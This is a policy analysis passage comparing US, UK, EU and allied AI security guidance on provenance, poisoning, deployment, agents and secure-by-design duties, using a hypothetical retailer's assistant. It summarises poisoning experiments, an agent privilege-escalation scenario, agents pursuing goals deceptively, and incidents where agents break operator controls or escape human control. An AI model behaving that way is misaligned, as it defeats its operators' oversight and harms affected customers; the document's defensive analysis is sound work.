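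The poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues appeared in October 2025, 15 months after the profile. They suggest that the first task is harder than it looks. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough for an attack made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If they were of average length, a reviewer who read 10,000 documents chosen at random from that text would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing even one. Automated filters can scan all of the text and might catch crudely poisoned documents, but a careful attacker could write ones that look normal.

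The same figures show that percentages can be a misleading measure of provenance. A developer that knew the origin of 99.9% of its training text would still have 625 times as much text of unknown origin as the attack needed. Text from a known source can also be unsafe, because strangers can edit many well-known websites.

Provenance records are still useful because a developer can use them to exclude sources that anyone can easily alter, or to limit how many documents it accepts from one contributor. Limiting the number makes more sense than limiting the share, because the results of the experiments depended on the number. Pellmore could cap the conversations it takes from each customer account, although a determined attacker might open several accounts. The records also help after an attack. NIST notes that being able to review training data can help developers find the root cause of a vulnerability.

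Despite their limits, the experiments are a good reason to give data provenance tracking a higher priority than NIST did in 2024.

### Tracking where a model came from

Task PS.3.2 is the closest NIST comes to asking developers to disclose a model's lineage. Developers should "Collect, safeguard, maintain, and share provenance data for all components of each software release", for example in a software bill of materials. NIST modified this task from the SSDF, gave it medium priority, and added three pieces of advice about AI.

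The first is a recommendation to "Track the provenance of an AI model and its components and derivatives", including the software libraries, frameworks and pipelines used to build the model. The second, also a recommendation, is to track models trained on sensitive data, such as payment details or health records, and to decide whether to restrict access to the model to people who may already see that data. The third, a consideration, is that developers should think about disclosing the provenance of the data used to train, test, fine-tune and align the model.

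Although the task does not explicitly mention base models, the downloaded language model is plainly a component of Pellmore's assistant. If Pellmore followed the task fully, it would record the model's origin and share the record. A company that wanted to disclose less could point out that the AI-specific advice is only to track models, and that the one item on disclosure is about data and is only a consideration.

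"Derivatives" are later models made from the current one. The profile's glossary does not define the word. A fine-tuned version is surely a derivative, but it is unclear whether the term covers a small model trained on a large model's answers. The maker of an open-weight model can realistically track only the derivatives it makes or hears about.

In a separate high-priority task, NIST recommends that developers verify the integrity, provenance and security of any existing model before using it, along with any datasets or other AI components they acquire. They should also scan and test the model for vulnerabilities and malicious content. So Pellmore has a high-priority task to check its base model, but the maker has only a medium-priority task to share the information Pellmore needs. This seems backwards, or at least awkward, because Pellmore can check only what the maker has recorded and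 published.

Booth and colleagues acknowledge that a model's lineage is hard to track. Developers can track versions of source code with ordinary methods, but the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and records of how people collected and processed the data are often incomplete. NIST asks organisations to document whatever their secure practices do not cover. It also asks developers to consider using an existing model instead of creating a new one.

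### How NIST drafted the profile, and its standing since 2025

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed NIST to write a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and dual-use foundation models. NIST held a workshop in January 2024, where speakers and attendees suggested how to adapt the framework. Four people from NIST, one from CISA and one from a private consultancy wrote the companion.

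Booth and colleagues published a draft on 29 April 2024 and took public comments until 2 June. OpenPolicy (2024), a company that helps businesses deal with policymakers, sent its comments on the last day. NIST published the final version on 26 July. This process was more open than the one for the joint guidelines, which were opened to feedback after publication. In the final profile, NIST thanks people for "numerous public comments" but does not list the changes it made in response, so an outsider would have to compare the two versions to see what effect the comments had.

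President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but companies can still use the profile voluntarily, as they could before. NIST had written it both in response to the order and under its responsibilities in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. NIST (2026) listed the profile among its AI security resources in slides for a January 2026 workshop.

NIST issued a draft of SSDF version 1.2 in December 2025 under a later executive order and took comments until 30 January 2026. The AI profile adds to version 1.1 and uses its task numbers, so NIST may have to update the profile if version 1.2 changes those tasks.

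### Control overlays

NIST is also trying to connect this advice to the security controls that federal agencies already use. Its catalogue, SP 800-53, includes controls on who may access a system and what it should log. An overlay is a selection of those controls adapted to a particular kind of system. In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing overlays for AI and opened a Slack channel where anyone could comment and contribute.

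The proposal covers five uses:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications;
- using a single AI agent;
- using several agents together;
- developing AI.

Pellmore's assistant belongs in the first group. For developers, NIST proposes to match the controls in SP 800-53 to the practices in the profile. This could matter because security staff who have never read the profile often know those controls well. An agency could then ask about protecting model weights in the same terms it uses for passwords and backups.

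Progress on the overlays has been slow. In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued for discussion an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay and an overview of the method, and asked for feedback by 13 February. On 20 October 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had the outline but no complete draft of any overlay. The publications that NIST listed between 19 August and 19 November did not include one either.

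NIST renamed the overlays project after an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". It did not alter documents it had already issued, so the profile keeps its title. In recent federal documents, "SI" often means what earlier ones called AI, including ordinary systems such as Pellmore's assistant.

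### Deployment and data security

NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) had already covered some of what NIST left out. It appeared in April 2024, three months before the final profile. According to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the NSA's partners were CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers deploying and operating AI systems that someone else developed. The NSA (2024) wrote it mainly for the owners of national security systems and the companies that supply the US military.

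Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Launches Guidance for Secure AI Deployment* describes three sets of practices. Organisations first prepare the network, partly by adopting a "zero trust" approach, in which no user or device is trusted merely because it is inside the network. They then validate the AI system before and during use, secure its APIs, monitor its behaviour and protect its weights. The third set covers longer-term operation.

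The NSA and its partners give more concrete advice on weights than NIST does. They tell organisations to "Aggressively isolate weight storage", for example in a protected vault, a separate high-security zone or a tamper-resistant device called a hardware security module. These modules usually hold small cryptographic keys, so a module would more plausibly store the key that decrypts the weights than a large model itself. The agencies also recommend turning off unneeded communication features in the hardware. They advise having APIs return only the data a task requires, to make it harder for an attacker to infer the training data from the model's answers.

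Much of this applies to Pellmore's assistant because it runs on a model that another company made. A vault for the weights would be excessive for the unmodified base model, but might be sensible for the version trained on customer complaints.

NSA published *AI Data Security* (2025) on 22 May 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) says that it builds on the deployment guidance and names CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as partners. Canada was not a partner this time. The intended readership was wider than for the deployment guidance, as CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) also recommends the document to federal agencies and to the owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

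The agencies focus on three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists these risks and reports that the agencies recommend ten steps for handling data, including tracking provenance and using trusted computing infrastructure. CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025) reports that another step is using digital signatures to verify trusted revisions.

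Signatures work well against someone who secretly changes a dataset after its owner has approved it, but they don't protect against poison that was already in the data when the owner signed it. Existing poison is the harder problem for a model trained on web pages, and the October 2025 experiments made it more worrying.

### Supply chains

Australia led the next joint document. In October 2025, the Australian government published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), on supply chain risks. An expanded joint version followed on 6 March 2026, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) hosts as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom joined it. The NSA was the only American signatory, although CISA had signed both earlier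 joint documents.

The Australian Signals Directorate says the main additions concern revising risk management, quarantining and testing data, and testing whether models perform as expected. Quarantine means storing outside data on isolated systems and scanning it for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks before moving it to internal systems. The agencies think prevention often works better than detection for data risks, which is consistent with the numbers from the poisoning experiments.

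On models, NCSC-NZ and its partners go further than NIST in telling customers what to demand. Organisations should "require and maintain" a software bill of materials and one for AI, or equivalent documentation. They should look for models whose makers are open about training data, safety evaluations and bias testing, and choose ones whose documentation lists data sources and known limitations. The agencies do not specifically ask for the name of the base model, but they want organisations to identify their suppliers and subcontractors and to have full visibility of the supply chain. It is hard to see how Pellmore could claim that visibility without knowing who made the model its own is built on.

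The agencies acknowledge that hashes and signatures cannot reveal changes made before publication. They say lineage tracking, which would record every change to a dataset since its creation, is still in development. They also suggest reproducible builds, in which a maker releases the components and instructions so that users can rebuild a model and compare the result. This will probably be rare for large models, since rebuilding one means paying to train it again.

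Two other suggestions are less common. An organisation can train several models on different datasets and compare them, because a model trained on poisoned data may give noticeably different answers. It can also prune, compress or fine-tune a downloaded model to disrupt malware hidden in the weights, though this often reduces performance somewhat. The agencies acknowledge that comparing models may be impractical for low-risk uses, and that it can be hard to verify how well the growing range of security tools works.

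The agencies refer readers to both NSA documents, so the deployment and data guidance was still current in March 2026.

### Agents

An AI agent pursues a goal by using tools and taking actions, with little or no human intervention at each step. Pellmore's assistant would become one if it could look up an order, decide that a refund was due and pay it. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on such systems with the NSA and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document itself, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), sorts the risks into five groups:

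- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its job requires, or an attacker steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** developers connect components without proper checks, or fail to separate one part of the system from another.
- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in an unintended or deceptive way, or an attacker manipulates it.
- **Structure:** an error or a malicious tool affects many connected agents.
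- **Accountability:** nobody can tell which agent or decision caused the harm.

In one of the agencies' scenarios, which closely resembles Pellmore's situation, an organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and adds a scheduling component from another company without reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on permissions it received at start-up, and the attacker moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

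To prevent this, the agencies recommend checking permissions each time an agent acts, separating agents with different jobs and requiring human approval for high-stakes actions. They also advise organisations to verify the source of outside components, keep a registry of them, allow only approved tools and versions, and use guidance on software bills of materials when buying agents. Provenance therefore has to cover tools as well as models and data. Because an agent can load new tools while it is running, a list that Pellmore compiled on the day of purchase could be out of date that same day.

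The agencies' boldest advice is to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In the same introduction, they note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work. The advice is cautious and clear, but many organisations were evidently already using agents beyond these limits before the agencies published it.

By October 2026, federal agencies were also addressing incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that break its operator's controls, without instruction from the operator or an attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices on these incidents for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies advise developers to monitor for unexpected activity, preserve evidence, strengthen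 containment before restarting an agent, notify the government and share information publicly. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) described voluntary guidance released in October 2026 as the federal government's most detailed on securing the sandboxes in which developers test models.

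## How the British code became a European standard, 2024 to 2026

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a draft code on AI security in May 2024 and a final version in January 2025. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose members include companies, governments and research bodies, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and a European standard that December. DSIT also published its evidence and an account of its changes, so outsiders can follow this text from draft to standard more closely than the joint guidelines or NIST's profile.

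DSIT based the draft on the 2023 joint guidelines. It proposed a voluntary code, followed by a global standard built on the code, both covering every kind of AI.

### The evidence behind the draft

DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* summarises the research that the department commissioned. IFF Research surveyed 350 British businesses that had adopted AI or were considering it. Of these, 47% had no cyber security practices specifically for AI, and another 13% were unsure. When asked whether they expected AI companies to build particular security features into their products, 39% said no and 33% were unsure, so at most 28% expected particular features.

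DSIT concluded that businesses knew too little about AI security. That is plausible, although a business without special practices for AI may still have good general security. The second result is more worrying, because DSIT hoped that AI companies would compete on security, and they have little reason to if their customers don't ask about it. DSIT expected a code to tell customers what to ask for.

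The other studies dealt with attacks and remedies. A risk assessment found 22 examples of attacks on AI, of which only a few were real incidents and the rest were demonstrations. Queen's University Belfast analysed 415 sources on AI security, 28% of them from industry. Mindgard, a security company, found 45 distinct recommendations in 67 sources. Together, the studies showed that AI systems had weaknesses and that many organisations offered advice, but they did not measure whether following the advice prevented attacks.

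DSIT also explained why it had rejected other options. It wanted more evidence and international agreement before regulating, and it thought industry should lead any certification scheme. It had considered a guide that AI developers would complete for their customers, describing the steps they had taken to secure a product. The guide would have been a natural place to name the base model. DSIT dropped the idea because of the burden on companies and possible legal liability, and because it doubted the guide would improve security more than a code would.

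### The call for views

DSIT planned to take comments for eight weeks, according to its *Letter to the Chair of the Communications and Digital Committee* (2024), sent two days before the launch. It took them for 12 weeks instead, from 15 May to 9 August 2024.

DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Most individual respondents were security or IT professionals (44%) or academics (20%). Of the 72 organisations that gave a headquarters location, 54% were in the UK, 26% in North America, 11% in Asia and 7% elsewhere in Europe.

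Respondents liked the general plan more than some of its details:

| Question | Yes | No | Don't know | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you agree with a voluntary code followed by a global standard? | 80% | 11% | 9% | 116 |
| Do you agree with the four roles in the draft? | 62% | 29% | 8% | 109 |
| Is there enough detail to improve security? | 45% | 32% | 23% | 107 |
| Do you agree with DSIT's analysis of the alternatives? | 64% | 20% | 15% | 98 |
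| Would the requirements have costs or other effects for your organisation? | 62% | 15% | 23% | 65 |

Between 83% and 90% of respondents supported each of the 12 draft principles. These figures are a rough guide to opinion at best, because people chose whether to respond and a trade or professional body with many members counted as one response. The IET, a professional body for engineers, says in its *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* that it has more than 155,000 members.

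Some opponents of the plan saw no need for a new standard, while others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory immediately. The technology trade body techUK (2024) reported that most members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code, though some supported the plan.

DSIT wrote that "a majority" had found the level of detail sufficient, but the figure was 45%. Even among those who said yes and explained their answer, the most common request was for more detail. DSIT kept the code short and commissioned the technology company Kainos to write a separate implementation guide.

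The evidence on cost was also thin, as very few organisations supplied figures. DSIT replied that it believed a successful attack would cost more than good security. It may well be right, but nobody quantified either side of that comparison.

### What DSIT changed

DSIT went through the principles one by one and explained what it had altered. It softened some duties and strengthened others.

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Code, January 2025 |
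|---|---|---|
| Staff training | Review the content at least every six months | Review it regularly |
| Recovery after an attack | Operators shall be able to restore a known good state | They should be able to |
| Adversarial testing | Evaluations should involve red teaming or similar tests | Operators and developers should use independent security testers |
| Hashes | Developers should include them in their documentation | Developers shall release them for components they share |
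| Guidance for users | Developers should provide it | Operators shall provide it |
| Poorly documented models | Developers shall justify using them and be ready to explain | Operators shall justify using them and share the documentation with users |
| Disposal | No principle | A new 13th principle |

DSIT removed the reference to red teaming because some respondents found the testing rules too prescriptive and no international framework for it had been agreed. It also removed a duty to tell users about additional model functions and to let them opt out, which respondents said would be difficult for open-source models. The department invited written comments and met some organisations in person. Penketh (2024), in *BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT’s submission*, mentions a round-table that a DSIT official organised.

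The draft code had reproduced the joint guidelines' list of considerations for choosing a model, including provenance. DSIT moved the list to the UK government's implementation guide to keep the level of detail consistent, so the word "provenance" does not appear in any of the final code's principles.

### Roles, principles and verbs

DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), published on 31 January 2025, assigns its duties to three main roles:

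- A **developer** creates or adapts an AI model or system.
- A **system operator** embeds or deploys one in its infrastructure.
- A **data custodian** controls permissions for the data that a system uses, and the integrity of that data.

One organisation can have several roles. Pellmore is a developer because it fine-tunes a model, a system operator because it runs the assistant, and a data custodian because it controls the support conversations. The draft defined a developer as someone who created a model or system. DSIT added "adapting" to the definition to reflect the open-source market, which makes it harder for a company like Pellmore to argue that only the maker of the base model is a developer.

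The data custodian was originally called a "data controller", a term that already has a meaning in data protection law. The code also defines end-users, who include employees and consumers, and "affected entities", the people and technologies that AI affects less directly. The code mostly provides these two groups with protection and information, although end-users share the duty to protect sensitive data.

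The code's 13 principles contain 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 include a requirement, marked by "shall", and 23 contain only recommendations, marked by "should". A company can ignore the code without penalty, but DSIT expects any company that wants to follow it to meet at least every requirement.

| Phase | Principles | With "shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
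| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |

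Developers "shall" test everything they release as part of a security assessment, but only "should" use independent testers, so Pellmore could meet the requirement with its own engineers. The monitoring provisions are weaker still, because operators "shall" keep logs of what the system and its users do, but only "should" analyse them.

Even a requirement worded with "shall" can allow considerable discretion. For example, operators shall apply controls to the risks they find, but they may take account of the cost and their own tolerance for risk.

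### Building on someone else's model

Under the code, Pellmore has to record more than it has to tell its customers. It must assess the security risks of any external component and carry out due diligence on outside providers. It must keep "a comprehensive inventory" of its assets and how they depend on one another, and this would have to include the downloaded base model. It must also re-run evaluations on released models it intends to use, so it cannot rely only on the scores in a model card.

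Developers "shall document and maintain a clear audit trail" of a system's design and their plans for maintaining it. A related provision extends the trail to the operation and life-cycle management of models, datasets and prompts. The documentation should cover much the same details as under the joint guidelines. Developers should also log changes to system prompts, since altering one sentence could change which refunds the assistant approves.

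The draft would have made developers validate that training data from public sources could not compromise their security. Under the final code, they shall instead record how they obtained such data, where it came from and how they used it, because DSIT accepts that they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". They should note at least the source, such as a web address, and the time of collection. If someone later reports that a page was poisoned in a particular week, a developer can check whether it collected the page then. Keeping records is more realistic than validation, given how few documents Souly and colleagues needed for an attack. Pellmore can keep such records for data it gathers, but it cannot recreate them for its base model.

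Pellmore must tell its customers how it will use and store their data, what the assistant's limitations are, and when it intends to update the model. It must also tell them about threats that the developers could not resolve, which would surely include prompt injection.

None of this requires Pellmore to name its base model. The closest provision concerns models that are "not well-documented or secured". An operator that uses one "shall be able to justify" the decision in writing, for example because there was no other supplier. It must also add safeguards, assess the risks and share the documentation with end-users in an accessible way. It would be hard to write a convincing justification without identifying the model.

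DSIT does not define "well-documented", so Pellmore decides for itself whether the duty applies. This gives companies an incentive to consider a model card good enough, because only those that admit their base model is poorly documented have to explain themselves to customers.

The maker of the base model has lighter duties towards Pellmore than Pellmore might want. Under the code, it "shall" release hashes for the files it shares, but only "should" pass on its documentation. DSIT made the documentation provision a recommendation because some developers might find it complicated. According to the code, some provisions for developers are also less applicable to open-source models. NIST's profile has a similar imbalance.

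### From specification to European standard

DSIT said it took the code to ETSI because industry has a key role there, ETSI's standards are free, and its process is usually fast. DSIT's *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) set out the plan to submit the code as the basis for a specification, TS 104 223, and the implementation guide as the basis for a companion report, TR 104 128.

ETSI completed its specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 15 April 2025, less than three months after DSIT published the code. UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* reported the same 13 principles and 72 provisions.

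An ETSI committee writes a technical specification, but a European standard has a higher status because, as the digital governance project CADE explains, national standards organisations formally review and approve it. The approval procedure for EN 304 223 ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted the standard on the last day. The final text, again called *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), gives these dates but not the vote count. ETSI's announcement, which SecurityWorldMarket reproduces in *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*, confirms that the national organisations voted.

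The standard gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), made its version valid from 31 December 2025, nine months before the deadline. EVS lists no EU directive or regulation linked to that version.

The text barely changed on its way through ETSI. The European standard has all 72 provisions from the British code, and not one moved between "shall" and "should". Most of the changes were to the material around them:

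- ETSI linked the roles to EU law. Developers can be "providers" under the EU's AI Act, and system operators can be "deployers", or providers if they change the system.
- It extended the system operator's role to include ongoing maintenance.
- It added a pointer to separate guidance, TS 104 216, on evaluating whether AI systems comply.

The last addition could matter most, because an assessor could use TS 104 216 to examine Pellmore's records against EN 304 223.

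ETSI's *A world first* (2026) calls the result the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the whole AI life cycle. It is formally a European standard, but its intended reach is global because companies anywhere can use it. DSIT (2025) had promised to update the British code to match, which should be easy because the provisions are almost identical.

### How much influence industry had

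People often complain that large firms dominate standards bodies. Meetings and drafting take a lot of expert time, which Google can spare more easily than Pellmore or a consumer group. DSIT presents industry's role as a strength. In its call for views, it described an "open, transparent, and consensus-based" system led by industry, with many kinds of participants.

ETSI's specification gives some support to the complaint. It lists 21 outside documents as "necessary for the application" of the text. Google, Cisco, Amazon, OpenAI and Nvidia wrote five of these, and IBM wrote a sixth with the World Economic Forum. Taken literally, this wording meant that a company needed OpenAI's framework for managing the risks of OpenAI's own models to apply a public specification. ETSI corrected this in the European standard, which says that none of the references is required for conformance.

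However, a government department, DSIT, wrote the provisions, and ETSI left them almost unchanged, so no company can have rewritten them there. DSIT also went ahead with the code although most of the techUK members who commented saw no need for it.

Companies had more opportunity to influence the text earlier. Eleven of them had contributed to the joint guidelines on which DSIT based its draft, and industry bodies took part in the consultation that led to the changes. Not all of those changes suited developers, because one gave them a firm duty to release hashes. DSIT does not say which organisations asked for which changes, so readers cannot tell whether it accepted large firms' requests more often than others'.

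The ETSI standard credits the Technical Committee Securing Artificial Intelligence but does not list who attended, who proposed amendments or how anyone voted. The joint guidelines at least named their contributors. The claim that large firms dominated the standard is therefore unproven, and the comparison of the texts suggests that the British government had the most influence on it.

Government experts could also balance the companies' influence on standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that the institutes several countries have set up to study advanced AI should help write standards. These institutes have technical expertise, international contacts and the ability to bring companies together, and they are part of government. The paper compares three arrangements: one limited to countries that signed a declaration at the 2024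 Seoul summit, one that adds China, and one open to all countries.

### The announcements of October 2026

On 12 October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) offered to work with companies and others to develop best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". It made the offer in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, three weeks after the Prime Minister committed the country to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and "with appropriate transparency".

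AISI argued that AI had advanced faster than the methods for managing its risks, and that some risks now appeared while a model was still in development. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) described the publication as guidance on gaps in training and evaluation. The institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". DSIT's code set a baseline for all AI systems and went to ETSI as a finished text, whereas AISI wants to work out methods for the most advanced models before anyone writes a standard.

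The government announced wider security measures on the same day. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists several:

- using advanced AI to find weaknesses in government systems, after pilots that helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential ones;
- exploring changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from AI risks, including systems that escape human control;
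- examining how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses;
- planning responses to incidents involving AI agents;
- supporting AI verification, which checks claims about how developers built and tested a system.

Verification could eventually help with model provenance, because a company's statement about its base model is useful only if someone can check it. The government promised details in the following months.

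In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Muncaster (2026) reported that Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks welcomed the focus on reporting but warned against heavy regulation. She said the success of mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the government defined an incident. She also wanted companies to monitor their agents as they run, because companies had disclosed some incidents months late.

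Muncaster also reported that AISI had resumed testing advanced models, after the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing them. The interruption exposed a weakness in a voluntary system. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill.

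Ministers had planned to change this. In its January 2025 response, DSIT said the government would place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful models and give AISI a basis in law. On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in Britain's approach. There were still no statutory powers to access models, and Britain also lacked independent verification of safety claims and mandatory incident reporting.

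## Secure by design, from voluntary pledge to legal duty, 2023 to 2027

The European Union had already made much of secure by design compulsory for software and devices, with full effect from December 2027, while British ministers were still deciding which AI duties to put into law. The United States started with a voluntary pledge and a condition for federal suppliers, but later dropped the condition.

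### What the three principles ask of a maker

After CISA and its partners published the three principles in April 2023, hundreds of people, companies and trade associations sent comments, most often asking for more detail. In October 2023, CISA and 17 other bodies issued a longer version with practical steps. They said that the principles also apply to makers of AI systems and models, although some practices may need changing.

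Taking ownership of customers' security means a maker judges itself by what happens to its customers, not only by its own effort and spending. If Pellmore licensed its assistant to other retailers, it could ship the refund tool switched on, with a guide explaining how to lock it down. The agencies advise against relying on such "hardening guides" because every customer has to find, understand and follow one, and small businesses often lack the staff. Under the first principle, Pellmore would ship the tool switched off and include security logs in the basic price. If an administrator removed the human approval step, the software would keep warning them. If an attacker got in because a retailer had left a protection off, Pellmore would consider making that protection the default, at no extra charge, instead of blaming the retailer.

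The agencies also ask makers to find the root cause of a flaw and remove the whole class of flaws it produces, because patching one flaw at a time often leaves similar ones elsewhere in the product.

Radical transparency means publishing evidence that outsiders can examine. Among other things, the agencies suggest publishing figures on how many customers run the latest version and an outline of the attacks the maker has planned for. They also want makers to give customers a software bill of materials (SBOM) for each product and to extend transparency to "the data and models used in AI/machine learning". If Pellmore followed this advice, the retailers would probably learn the name of its base model. The joint guidelines asked for less a month later, but the advice on AI data and models is only one sentence in a long list of voluntary steps.

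The agencies dismiss the worry that openness gives attackers a roadmap, saying attackers are "doing just fine" without one. They call the evidence for this overwhelming but cite none. Their argument is also weaker for models than for ordinary software. Britain's NCSC, which signed the guide, warned in 2022 that an attacker who knows a product's base model can practise attacks on a copy of that model.

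The last principle concerns senior management. The agencies advise a maker to publicly name an executive responsible for secure by design, reward teams that build secure products, and describe the programme in its financial reports. They acknowledge that few companies could do everything on their lists at once, and that smaller ones may struggle with many steps.

### The American pledge

CISA turned part of this advice into a pledge in May 2024. Companies that signed promised a good-faith effort over the following year towards seven goals:

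- more customers using multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password;
- fewer default passwords;
- a reduction in at least one whole class of vulnerability;
- more customers installing security patches;
- a published policy allowing outsiders to look for flaws and report them;
- accurate and prompt public records of vulnerabilities;
- better means for customers to find evidence of a break-in.

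None of the goals is specific to AI. CISA announced 68 signatories at launch and later reported more than 250 in *Building Secure Design Ecosystem*.

The pledge's effect is much harder to determine. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* collects the signatories' own accounts of their work, which help customers choose between products but are not an independent measurement. Companies that volunteered were probably more interested in security than those that did not, so even a real improvement among them might have happened without the pledge. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* pointed out that the goals were not legally binding and that CISA could do little if a company chose only the ones it liked. It contrasted this with Britain, which had legislated against default passwords in smart devices.

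### The form for federal suppliers

The US government had more leverage over companies that wanted to sell to it. In 2022, the White House budget office required agencies to collect signed statements from software producers, and CISA drew up the common form. A producer declared, among other things, that it built its software in secure environments, checked it for vulnerabilities and, as far as feasible, kept provenance records for its own code and third-party components.

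President Biden issued a directive to write the process into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard rules for federal contracts. The Trump administration retracted that directive before it withdrew the requirement itself in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). A few days before the withdrawal, budget office official Nick Polk announced that the administration would remove "some very burdensome compliance requirements", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

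In the memorandum that ended the requirement, Vought argued that the rule had put compliance ahead of "genuine security investments" and ignored the danger of insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write their own policies for checking it. If an agency asks for an SBOM for a cloud platform, the list should describe the software that is actually running.

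Vought had a point in calling the old process unproven, since a signed form shows what a company declared, not how secure its software is. But the memorandum gives no figures on the cost of the process or the attacks it may have prevented, so the case for dropping it is unproven too. The new arrangement may not be simpler for suppliers. Morrison Foerster expects the "ad hoc approach" to create more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026). If Pellmore sold its assistant to three agencies, it might have to answer three different sets of questions.

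### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that companies supply commercially in the EU. It covers websites only if they support a product's functions, so Pellmore's assistant would probably be exempt while it stays on the shop's website. Many AI services that people use only through a browser may be exempt for the same reason, though a separate EU directive covers larger cloud providers.

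Suppose instead that Pellmore sells its own internet-connected washing machine and puts the assistant in the machine's app to diagnose faults. The act would cover the machine, the app and any of Pellmore's servers that the app needs in order to work. It would not cover the rented translation service, which another company designed and runs.

As the manufacturer, Pellmore would have to assess the machine's cybersecurity risks before selling it and design it accordingly. Many of its duties resemble the advice from CISA and its partners.

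| Subject | What CISA and its partners advise | What an EU manufacturer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | Ship products with the main protections switched on | The same, unless a business customer agrees otherwise for a tailor-made product |
| Updates | Make upgrading easy and publish figures on who has upgraded | Provide security updates, normally free, for at least five years or the product's expected life if shorter |
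| Logs | Supply security logs at no extra charge | Record relevant activity inside the product and let users opt out |
| Other people's components | Vet open-source software and help to maintain it | Exercise due diligence and report flaws to the component's maker |
| SBOM | Make it available to customers | Draw one up; sharing it with customers is optional |
| Senior management | Publicly name a responsible executive | No equivalent duty |

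Manufacturers must also supply security updates separately from new functions "where technically feasible". This would help with a problem the joint guidelines left open, because Pellmore could install a security fix overnight and take a week to test everything else. Separating updates works well for ordinary code, but retraining a model can change its security and its general behaviour together, so AI companies may often be able to argue that separation is not feasible.

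The rules on components could place a heavy burden on Pellmore. The act does not treat developers as manufacturers if they give away open-source software and make no money from it, but Pellmore must still exercise due diligence when it uses that software as a component. So if its base model qualifies as open-source software, Pellmore could be held responsible for a model whose training it never saw, while the model's maker would have few duties or none, even though the maker carries more of the responsibility under the joint guidelines.

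The SBOM must list at least the product's top-level dependencies, which are the components it uses directly. The act's security annex does not mention model weights or training data, so it is unclear whether Pellmore would have to list its base model. The European Commission can settle this by specifying what an SBOM must contain. Even then, customers might never see the list, because Pellmore would have to give it only to the authorities, and only when they had good reason to ask.

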